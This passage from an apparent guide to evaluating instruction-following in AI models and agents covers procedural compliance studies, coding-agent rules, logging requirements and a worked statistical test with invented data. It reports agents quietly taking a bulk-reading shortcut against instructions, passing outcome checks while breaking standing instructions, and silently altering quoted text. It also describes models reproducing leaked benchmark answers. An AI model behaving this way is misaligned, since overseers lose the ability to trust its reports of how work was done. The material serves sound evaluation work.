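| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 60% | 70% | 93% |

Shin argues that a gap is inevitable when training rewards only what a model writes and not what it does. But the same trained models went from 0% to as much as 100% when the wording changed, so the 0% isn't a fixed property of them. The plain wording, "check these files", rules out a batch less clearly than an explicit ban. A single correction also fixed the behaviour in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it.

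Removing the tools for reading files in bulk raised compliance from 0% to 74.7%. Some of the increase was automatic, because the main shortcut was gone. Still, if a procedure matters, developers are safer making the shortcut impossible than asking the agent not to use it.

Compliance also depended on the procedure. Models recorded a reason for each decision in 97% of sessions but masked personal data before analysing it in only 4%. The masking task had no bulk tool, so that shortcut can't explain the failures. Shin suggests that training rewards written explanations more than doing steps in the right order, but the comparison between tasks doesn't test this.

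People who saw only the text of a session were bad at judging whether the model had followed the procedure. Nine raters examined 29 pairs of sessions, and their majority vote recognised none of the 15 sessions in which it had. Judge models averaged 40% to 53% accuracy with three possible answers, somewhat better than guessing. This is unsurprising, since an agent that reads 50 files one by one may write the same report as one that reads them together.

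### Rules for coding agents

Coding agents often work under dozens of standing rules, many of them about procedure. In *Harness-IF*, Huang and colleagues compiled 642 such rules based on the instruction files of public software projects. They labelled 282 as opposing what models do by default, 115 as matching it and 245 as neutral.

Some of these labels come from re-running tasks without the rule (see the chapter on defaults). This method required at least five of nine models to agree, and only 287 of the rules had enough evidence. The other labels come from earlier judgements or have no clear origin. The main test produced verdicts on 256 rules.

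Huang and colleagues used the record of the run and the resulting files to judge whether the agent followed each rule. They allowed the verdict "not applicable". If a rule says to run the tests after changing the database and the agent never changes the database, the run doesn't show whether the agent would follow the rule, and counting the rule as a pass would inflate the score.

In about 77% of the failures, the agent did too little, breaking a rule that required an action or set a minimum. This is mostly because the test had many more of these rules. Agents broke them 23.8% of the time, compared with 20.8% for rules that banned or limited something.

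The verdicts are fairly uncertain. A judge model helped decide 86.8% of them, and when Huang and colleagues tried a different judge on 116 cases, it agreed only 62.1% of the time. Programs alone decided the rest, and there the models scored 13 points lower on opposing rules than they did overall, compared with 6 points lower in the full test. The judge's errors therefore probably don't explain why models did worse on opposing rules.

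A smaller experiment placed conflicting rules in different parts of an agent's instructions. The agent usually followed rules in the system prompt, the project's instruction file and the user's message over rules in the descriptions of tools and skills. Where a developer puts a rule can therefore affect whether the agent follows it.

### Success that breaks an instruction

*MultiVerse* tests agents on everyday tasks across 35 simulated services, such as email and calendars. In one example, the agent has to reply to an email from the user's husband about dinner. It also has a standing instruction to text him afterwards and ask him to check his email.

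Each attempt gets up to four checks. A program and a judge model examine the final state of the services, a second judge examines the agent's final message, and a third checks whether the agent followed the standing instructions. Only the third judge has access to the sequence of actions.

This explains how 30.6% of failed attempts, the share given in the first chapter, could break an instruction but pass every other check. The figure covers only the two groups of tasks that had such instructions, and some of the violations were in the content or format of the final message rather than in how the agent did the task.

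The models had different strengths. GPT-6 Astra violated 1.1% of the instructions about when to ask for clarification or go ahead. GLM 5.2 had the lowest violation rate for instructions about procedure, such as avoiding redundant tool calls, at 10.0%. One successful attempt is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. Averaged over all models and tasks, agents succeeded in 49.2% of attempts but solved only 32.9% of tasks in all three runs.

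Human reviewers agreed with the instruction judge in every case they audited, a much higher rate than in *Harness-IF*. However, the reviewers could see the judge's verdict and explanation, which may have influenced them.

### What the logs must record

The evidence a tester needs depends on the instruction.

| Instruction | What the log must contain |
|---|---|
| Never name a customer. | Every response, and the turn in which the instruction began or ended |
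| Change only Tomasz Zielinski's date. | The full document before and after the edit |
| Read each log file separately. | Every tool call, with the files it opened and what it returned |
| Mask customer names before analysing the logs. | The order of the calls and the text passed to each one |
| Ask before changing the checkout. | Messages and actions on one timeline, including the user's reply |
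| Don't open the payment database. | Every attempt to access it, including failed ones and those by scripts or other agents |

The software that runs the tools should write the log, because the model's own account can be wrong. The log should also include any script the agent runs or a record of each file the script opens. If a script opens 50 files, a list of tool calls may show only one entry, "run script", and the tester can't tell from that how the agent read the files.

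Checking whether an agent obeyed a ban requires the most complete records. One log entry can prove that the agent opened the payment database, but proving that it didn't requires logs that cover every route it could have used to reach the database.

Opening a file doesn't prove that the agent examined it either. Shin planted errors in the files to test this. The engineer could do the same by adding a harmless but unusual line to three of the fifty log files and asking the agent to report anything unusual. An agent that opens all fifty files but reports none of the added lines has followed the procedure literally without achieving its purpose.

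The log should also contain the exact instructions the model received, where each one appeared, and whether it was still in the context window when the model acted. Otherwise, a tester might blame the model for breaking a rule that the software had already removed from the context. The log should record why each attempt ended, too. *MultiVerse* retries attempts that stop because of a temporary fault in a provider's service, but counts an attempt as a failure if the agent runs out of allowed calls.

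## One complete test, worked through

Suppose the online shop wants to know whether a model quotes error messages because the request tells it to, or only because incident reports usually quote them. The small test below covers only that requirement and uses invented data.

The tester collects notes on 120 outages. Each set of notes is one task, and the model gets it with five versions of the shop's request, which differ in one sentence.

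| Condition | The sentence that changes |
|---|---|
| Full | Quote the error message exactly as it appears in the notes. |
| Deleted | (none) |
| Harmless text | You will find the notes on the outage below this request. |
| Reversed | Describe the error message in your own words, without quoting it. |
| Reworded | Copy the error text from the notes without changing a character. |

The "deleted" version shows how often the model quotes the message by default. It is also shorter than the "full" version, so the "harmless text" version makes a fairer comparison. Each of the four sentences has 11 words, so any difference between "full" and "harmless text" should come from what the sentence says. Comparing "deleted" with "harmless text" shows whether adding any sentence at all makes a difference.

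The full sentence might also work just by drawing attention to the error message. The reversed sentence also draws attention to it but asks for the opposite, so comparing the two shows whether the model follows the instruction's meaning. Comparing "full" with "reworded" isolates the effect of the wording.

The added text has to be harmless. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) lengthens prompts with words that may restate what the prompt already contains but can't add facts, constraints or caveats. Even a careful control can fail. In *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026), a study of shortening a model's earlier reasoning, a control paraphrase of about the same length lowered the success rate from 68 of 69 to 59 of 69, so it couldn't isolate the effect of length. The shop's tester should therefore check that reports written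 with the harmless sentence still meet the other requirements.

### Rules to fix before the first run

The model answers every version of every task three times, which makes 120 × 5 × 3 = 1,800 requests. Each request starts a new conversation so that conflicting instructions, such as "without quoting it" and "Quote the error message exactly", don't appear in the same one.

A shared session also caused the false finding of refusals in Gupta's study of over-compliance. Claude Haiku 4.5 probably had its earlier refusals in context and continued the pattern, much as models in Camassa and Shiller's experiment continued a series of "EU" replies.

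The tester also records which model answered, because the same model name can point to a newer version a month later. For this reason, *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) gives the dates of its requests. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) logs both the name used in its requests, "claude-haiku-5.5", and the dated version behind that name, "claude-haiku-5.5-20261007".

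The log should include settings such as the reasoning level and the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is. The tester should use the settings that the shop will use. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, because this can change the model's behaviour and its average score.

Each response gets one of six codes. The examples are for the full version.

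| Code | What happened |
|---|---|
| Met | The report quotes the message exactly. |
| Omitted | The report doesn't give the message in any form. |
| Altered silently | The report summarises or tidies the message without saying so. |
| Altered and flagged | The report summarises the message and says that it did. |
| Refused | The model declines, or the provider's filter blocks the answer. |
| No response | Nothing usable arrives after three attempts. |

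A program searches for the exact message, ignoring line breaks. Two people who don't know which version of the request produced each report assign the remaining codes and note whether the report mentions any omission.

Separate codes matter because models can fail in more than one way. *DeflectBench* (2026) asked models to write arguments containing particular fallacies. When the models that refused most often did comply, they used a different fallacy from the one requested about half the time. A refusal rate alone would not show this.

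The test also needs a rule for technical faults. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) retries requests after connection errors without counting the errors against the model, but allows only three attempts at a valid answer. An empty response isn't always a technical fault, though. In one run of *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a content filter blocked all 47 of Claude Fable 5's failed responses, according to the logs.

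Finally, the tester decides how to combine the three runs before seeing any results. Here, a task counts as "quoted" if at least two of its three reports contain the exact message. A tester who chose the rule afterward could pick whichever one gave the most interesting answer.

### A rate and its interval

These are the invented results:

| Condition | Tasks quoted, out of 120 | Share |
|---|---|---|
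| Full | 102 | 85.0% |
| Deleted | 54 | 45.0% |
| Harmless text | 51 | 42.5% |
| Reversed | 12 | 10.0% |
| Reworded | 90 | 75.0% |

The model quotes the message in nearly half of the tasks without being told to. The instruction adds 42.5 percentage points compared with a harmless sentence of the same length, and the reversed instruction lowers the share to 10%. So the model is responding to what the instruction means.

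Another 120 outages would give slightly different shares. A 95% confidence interval shows how far the true rate could plausibly be from the measured one. If *p* is the measured share, *n* the number of tasks and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For the full version, it runs from 77.5% to 90.3%.

The more familiar formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 78.6% to 91.4%, which is close to the Wilson interval. It is unreliable in small tests with extreme results. If a model passed 20 of 20 tasks, this formula would give an interval of 100% to 100%, as if no failure were possible, while the Wilson interval would run from 83.9% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations of many tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, the familiar 95% interval contained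 the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one.

### Comparing the same tasks

The reworded instruction scored 75%, and the original scored 85%. Both versions used the same 120 outages, so the tester can compare their results task by task.

| | Reworded: quoted | Reworded: not quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Full: quoted | 84 | 18 |
| Full: not quoted | 6 | 12 |

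The result was the same under both wordings in 96 tasks, so those tasks don't show which wording works better. Of the other 24, the original wording did better in 18 and the new one in 6.

Some tasks would change even if the tester sent the same prompt again. But if the wording made no difference, a task would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 in 24 fair tosses is

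2 × (C(24,18) + C(24,19) + … + C(24,24)) / 2²⁴ = 2 × 190,051 / 16,777,216 ≈ 0.023

C(24,18) is the number of ways to choose 18 tasks out of 24. The calculation is the exact McNemar test, which *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) also uses to compare agents' rule violations in matched runs.

A *p*-value of 0.023 means that splits at least this uneven would occur about 2.3% of the time if the wording were irrelevant. It is not the probability that the wording is irrelevant. The paired 95% interval for the 10-point drop runs from 2.2 to 17.8 points, so the size of the effect is also uncertain. If the tester had treated the two versions as separate sets of tasks, the interval would have run from just below zero to about 20 points, and the result would have looked inconclusive.

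The same method works for the other comparisons.

| Comparison | Quoted only under the first | Quoted only under the second | Exact *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full and harmless text | 55 | 4 | below 0.001 |
| Full and reversed | 92 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| Full and reworded | 18 | 6 | 0.023 |
| Deleted and harmless text | 11 | 8 | 0.65 |

Four tests give four chances of a false alarm. Holm's method corrects for this by multiplying the smallest *p*-value by four, the next by three, and so on. The *p*-value for rewording is the third smallest, so it becomes 2 × 0.023 ≈ 0.045, still just below the usual limit of 0.05.

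The 0.65 in the last row doesn't prove that the harmless sentence had no effect, because the 95% interval for that difference runs from −4.6 to 9.6 points. If the tester had decided in advance that differences of less than 10 points don't matter, this interval would be reasonable evidence that the sentence was harmless enough. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such limits beforehand and compares a model with itself, where there is no true difference. The shop could make the same kind of comparison by running the full version twice. A clear difference between the two batches would point to a fault in the procedure or a change in the model between runs.

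A test of 120 tasks can easily miss small effects. By Miller's formula for planning a test, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 11 percentage points if results differ between the two versions on about 20% of tasks. Detecting a 5-point difference equally often would take about 630 tasks.

### Why 360 reports are not 360 independent results

The full version produced three reports for each of 120 tasks, or 360 in total. The three reports on one outage tend to succeed or fail together. For example, a long message full of symbols may cause trouble in every run. Counting all 360 reports as independent would therefore make the confidence interval too narrow.

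| Reports that quote the message | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 90 | 12 | 6 | 12 |

Overall, 300 of the 360 reports quote the message, or 83.3%. The standard error measures how much such a figure would typically vary from one sample to another. The ordinary formula assumes that the reports are independent and gives 0.0197, or about 2 points. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which adds a term for results that belong together:

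SE = √(SE₀² + (1/*n*²) · Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*))

SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, *n* is the number of reports, *s̄* is the average score, and *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores (1 or 0) of two different reports on the same task. The sum covers every such pair in both orders. If two reports on a task both score above average or both score below it, the product of their differences from the average is positive, which increases the standard error.

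Here the sum is 64, so

SE = √(0.0197² + 64/360²) ≈ 0.0297

The 95% interval is therefore ±5.8 points instead of ±3.9. Averaging the three scores for each task and applying the ordinary formula to the 120 averages gives almost the same interval.

The correction can be much larger. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Prompts can also be related without being repeats. If the tester had made three versions of the notes for each of 40 outages, the 120 tasks would form 40 clusters. The coin-toss calculation would also be invalid, because it assumes independent tasks. The clustered formula also needs enough clusters, and Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals were unreliable in small tests.

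Extra runs have limited value for the same reason. They reduce the randomness in each task's result, but only adding more outages reduces the uncertainty that comes from which outages happened to be in the sample.

### Missing responses

The codes show what happened in the individual reports.

| Code | Full | Reworded | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 300 | 270 | 300 |
| Omitted | 12 | 15 | 9 |
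| Altered silently | 30 | 57 | 36 |
| Altered and flagged | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Refused | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| No response | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Total | 360 | 360 | 360 |

Rewording led to 30 fewer successes, and silent alterations account for 27 of the 30. The shop should worry more about these alterations than about refusals, because they could lead a colleague to search the logs for a message that never existed.

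For the reversed version, "altered silently" means that the report quotes the message anyway. A program that checked only that the message wasn't quoted would pass 321 of the 360 responses. But 12 of those are missing and 9 don't mention the error, so the model followed the instruction in 300.

Including missing responses in the total lowers the measured rate, which makes a model look worse if the test counts successes and better if it counts failures. In the full version, the success rate drops from 85.5% of completed responses (300 of 351) to 83.3% of all requests. AlShikh's override rate for Claude Opus 5.5, which counts failures, drops from 46.3% of completed responses to 42.8% of all scheduled prompts (62 of 145).

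The higher figure applies to all 145 prompts only if the missing responses would have had overrides at the same rate. That may be wrong, for example if the model fails more often on sensitive requests. A tester should publish both rates and the number of missing responses.

Leaving out that number can seriously mislead readers. *InsightPro* (2026), which compares systems that generate research ideas, averages scores over successful outputs only. One combination of system and model failed to deliver an idea in 155 of 190 cases, so its average covers only 35 ideas. The paper does report the failures in a separate table.

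A similar question is whether to count refusals as failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) does, because its questions are basic and harmless. The same reasoning applies to incident reports, but not to a test that includes harmful requests.

### Keeping the prompts out of training data

If the shop publishes its 120 tasks, a later model may learn them in training. The model could then pass by remembering the answers.

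*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found strong evidence that this happens. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base was given one problem from HumanEval, a public coding test. It solved the problem and then wrote out the next four word for word, including a typo in the original. Across the study's runs, it reproduced 96% of the test's problems together with their reference solutions, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

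A leaked task can also make a model appear to fail at following instructions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an audit in which the model Kimi K3.1 reproduced rules from a benchmark's hidden tests without having been given them. When the auditors edited a task to contradict such a rule, the model kept applying the old one. In the shop's test, a model that had learned the full version might quote the message even when the reversed version forbids quoting it.

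Rewording the prompts isn't enough to protect a test whose answers have leaked into training data. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) trained models on the hidden answers to some tasks but not others. This raised accuracy on the exposed tasks by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, and by 3.2 to 10.3 points when the tasks were paraphrased. Singh repeated each training record 32 times, so these figures don't estimate the effect of an accidental leak.

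Kutomanov points out that IFEval's prompts have been public since 2023 and that later tests reuse them. Generating new tasks for every measurement avoids this problem. The shop can keep its notes private and, before each later round, replace the names, times and error messages with new ones of similar difficulty.

### What the shop still wouldn't know

The test has many outages but only one rewording, so the 10-point drop applies only to this pair of sentences. Adding another thousand outages wouldn't show how the model handles other wordings. The tester would need several rewordings of the instruction to measure that, and could then report reliable@k.

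The shop also wouldn't know why the new sentence did worse. "Error text" might suggest a longer passage from the log than "error message" does, so the two sentences may differ slightly in meaning. Asking several people what each sentence requires would help settle this.

Quoting a string is also one of the easiest requirements to define. A model that copies every error message perfectly could still turn "switch off automatic retries" into "consider reviewing retry behaviour", or drop the instruction after twenty rounds of edits. The tester would need a separate test for each of those failures, and would have to rerun all the tests when the provider updates the model.
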